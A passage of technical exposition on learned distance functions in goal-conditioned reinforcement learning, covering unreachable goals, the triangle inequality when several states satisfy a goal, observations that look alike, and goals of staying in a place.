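*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) learns a symmetric distance by training on pairs of states from the same trajectory and using the average travel time in both directions. Given only the single trip above, such a method would estimate three steps both from A to D and from D to A, because it has data for only one direction.

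None of these numbers measures the true distance, which is one step if the door works and infinite if someone has locked it. The recording is the same in both cases, so any method that learns only from the recording must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. If the learned distance is 500 steps, the agent cannot tell from that number alone whether the recorded routes add up to 500 steps, or whether there was no recorded route and training happened to stop when the estimate reached 500.

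Training several networks can help, because their estimates may differ for pairs that the data do not cover. Such differences are a sign of missing knowledge, but they do not show whether a route exists. Proving that a goal is unreachable takes much more data. In a deterministic environment, a dataset proves this if it contains every action in every state the agent can reach and none of them leads to the goal. For the ring, a single failed attempt at the door from D would be enough. With continuous actions, no finite dataset can include every action.

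Even if a goal were proven unreachable, a network could not express this as an ordinary distance, because an output of 1,000 means that a trip of 1,000 steps exists. If the network uses 1,000 to mean "unreachable", a planner will choose an impossible route through a locked door over a real route of 1,200 steps. A finite code for "unreachable" is safe only if it is larger than the length of every shortest trip. In a deterministic environment with 100 states, no shortest trip takes more than 99 steps, so 100 would do, but a robot with continuous positions and speeds has no such obvious limit. An arrival value of 0 does mean "unreachable", but a network could hardly distinguish it from the tiny value of a very long trip.

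The graph search avoids this problem because it can give an edge infinite length by deleting it, and can then find that no path is left. When that happens, Eysenbach and colleagues' agent heads straight for the goal, since a missing path may only mean that the graph has a gap.

### Goals that several states satisfy

People rarely care about every detail of a goal state. Many positions satisfy the goal "be in the kitchen", and the natural distance to such a goal is the distance to the nearest state that satisfies it. Distances defined this way can violate the triangle inequality.

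When several states satisfy a goal, adding nearest distances can underestimate the length of a trip through that goal to another. Suppose states x and y both satisfy the first goal. An agent in s can reach x in one step, but it can reach y only by going through the second goal. The second goal is ten steps from x and one step from y. The nearest distance from s to the first goal is therefore 1, and the nearest distance from the first goal to the second is also 1, which gives a sum of 2. The actual trip takes 1 + 10 = 11 steps. The sum is too low because it combines the distance for arriving in x with the distance for leaving from y.

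The triangle inequality has not failed for individual states. It fails here because its proof needs the stop to be the same state for both parts of the trip. Taking the worst state for the second part restores a valid bound. If G is the set of states that satisfy the first goal,

d(s,g) ≤ (distance from s to the nearest state in G) + (largest distance from any state in G to g).

Whichever state in G the agent enters, the rest of its trip takes at most the largest distance. In the example, the bound is 1 + 10 = 11, which is exact, but the bound can also be very loose. If the agent could reach y in two steps, the best trip would take three steps, but the bound would still be 11. If a single state in G were a dead end, the bound would be infinite. Finding the shortest trip through G requires adding the two parts of the trip for each state and taking the smallest sum.

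The same rule works between sets. Each state in the starting set has a distance to its nearest state in the target set, and the largest of these is the distance from the starting set to the target set. This is called the directed Hausdorff distance, and it obeys the triangle inequality whenever the distances between states do.

Goal regions in continuous spaces raise the same issue. An agent that only has to enter a region stops at the near edge, but the shortest path to its next goal may start from the far edge. A planner that adds up edge-to-edge distances omits the distance across each region where the agent stops. Replanning from the agent's actual state, as Eysenbach and colleagues do, corrects the estimate for the rest of the trip but cannot undo the choice of x over y.

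Venkattaramanujam and colleagues found that a goal region can grow during training. Their agent's episode ended as soon as its learned distance to the goal fell below a threshold, so it only practised reaching the edge of the region. As the agent became faster, the learned distances shrank, which brought more states within the threshold and let the agent stop even farther from the goal. The region grew much less when they learned the distance from random moves made at the end of each episode, because random behaviour does not get faster with training. Both versions reached about the same share of goals when success meant getting within a fixed straight-line distance of the goal.

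### States that look alike

An agent that sees only part of the state has a similar problem, because each observation can stand for several states. For example, a corridor has rooms numbered from 10 down to 0 by their true distance to the goal, and rooms 9 and 1 look the same. A network is trained on recorded trips that all go straight from room 10 to the goal, and it learns the average number of steps left for each observation. It gives 5 for rooms 9 and 1 and the correct number for every other room.

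This average is accurate, but it traps the agent in two places. An agent that starts in room 10 moves to room 9, which looks five steps from the goal, and stays there because room 8 looks farther away. An agent that starts in room 7 stops at room 2, because room 1 looks five steps from the goal. More data of the same kind would not change this, but remembering the previous room would, because an agent that has just left room 10 must be in room 9.

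An optimistic method produces a different error. To an agent that cannot distinguish rooms 9 and 1, chance seems to decide whether the next room is the goal or room 8. Park and colleagues acknowledge that HIQL, which uses the optimistic expectile method, may overestimate values in such cases. With underestimates weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates and no discounting, HIQL would place rooms 9 and 1 both 1.9 steps from the goal and room 10 only 2.9.

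Camera images do not always leave out this much. Park and colleagues also tested HIQL in the large four-legged maze with images in place of the robot's coordinates, and it still succeeded about 80 percent of the time. The walls and the colour of the floor showed where the robot was.

### Staying at the goal

Arrival time also fails to describe goals of remaining somewhere, such as keeping a car in a parking space or a robot upright. Suppose a car can either reach a parking space in five steps, moving too fast to stop there, or brake and come to rest in it after eight. Judged by arrival time, the faster approach is better. If the reward is instead 1 for every step in the space and γ = 0.9, passing through for one step is worth 0.59 and stopping for good is worth 4.3.

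A task that requires staying in a region can sometimes be restated as reaching a different goal. In a deterministic environment, one can replace the parking space with the set of states in it from which the car can stay there, such as those where it is at rest. The time needed to reach this set is an ordinary distance, eight steps in the example. If the car only has to stay for 20 steps, one can add a counter to the state and make "in the space, with the counter at 20" the goal. The first change requires someone to know which states allow staying, and the second enlarges the state that the network has to learn about.

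If wind or other disturbances can always push the agent away, it cannot be certain of staying in any state. The useful measure is then the discounted occupancy of the goal rather than the arrival time.
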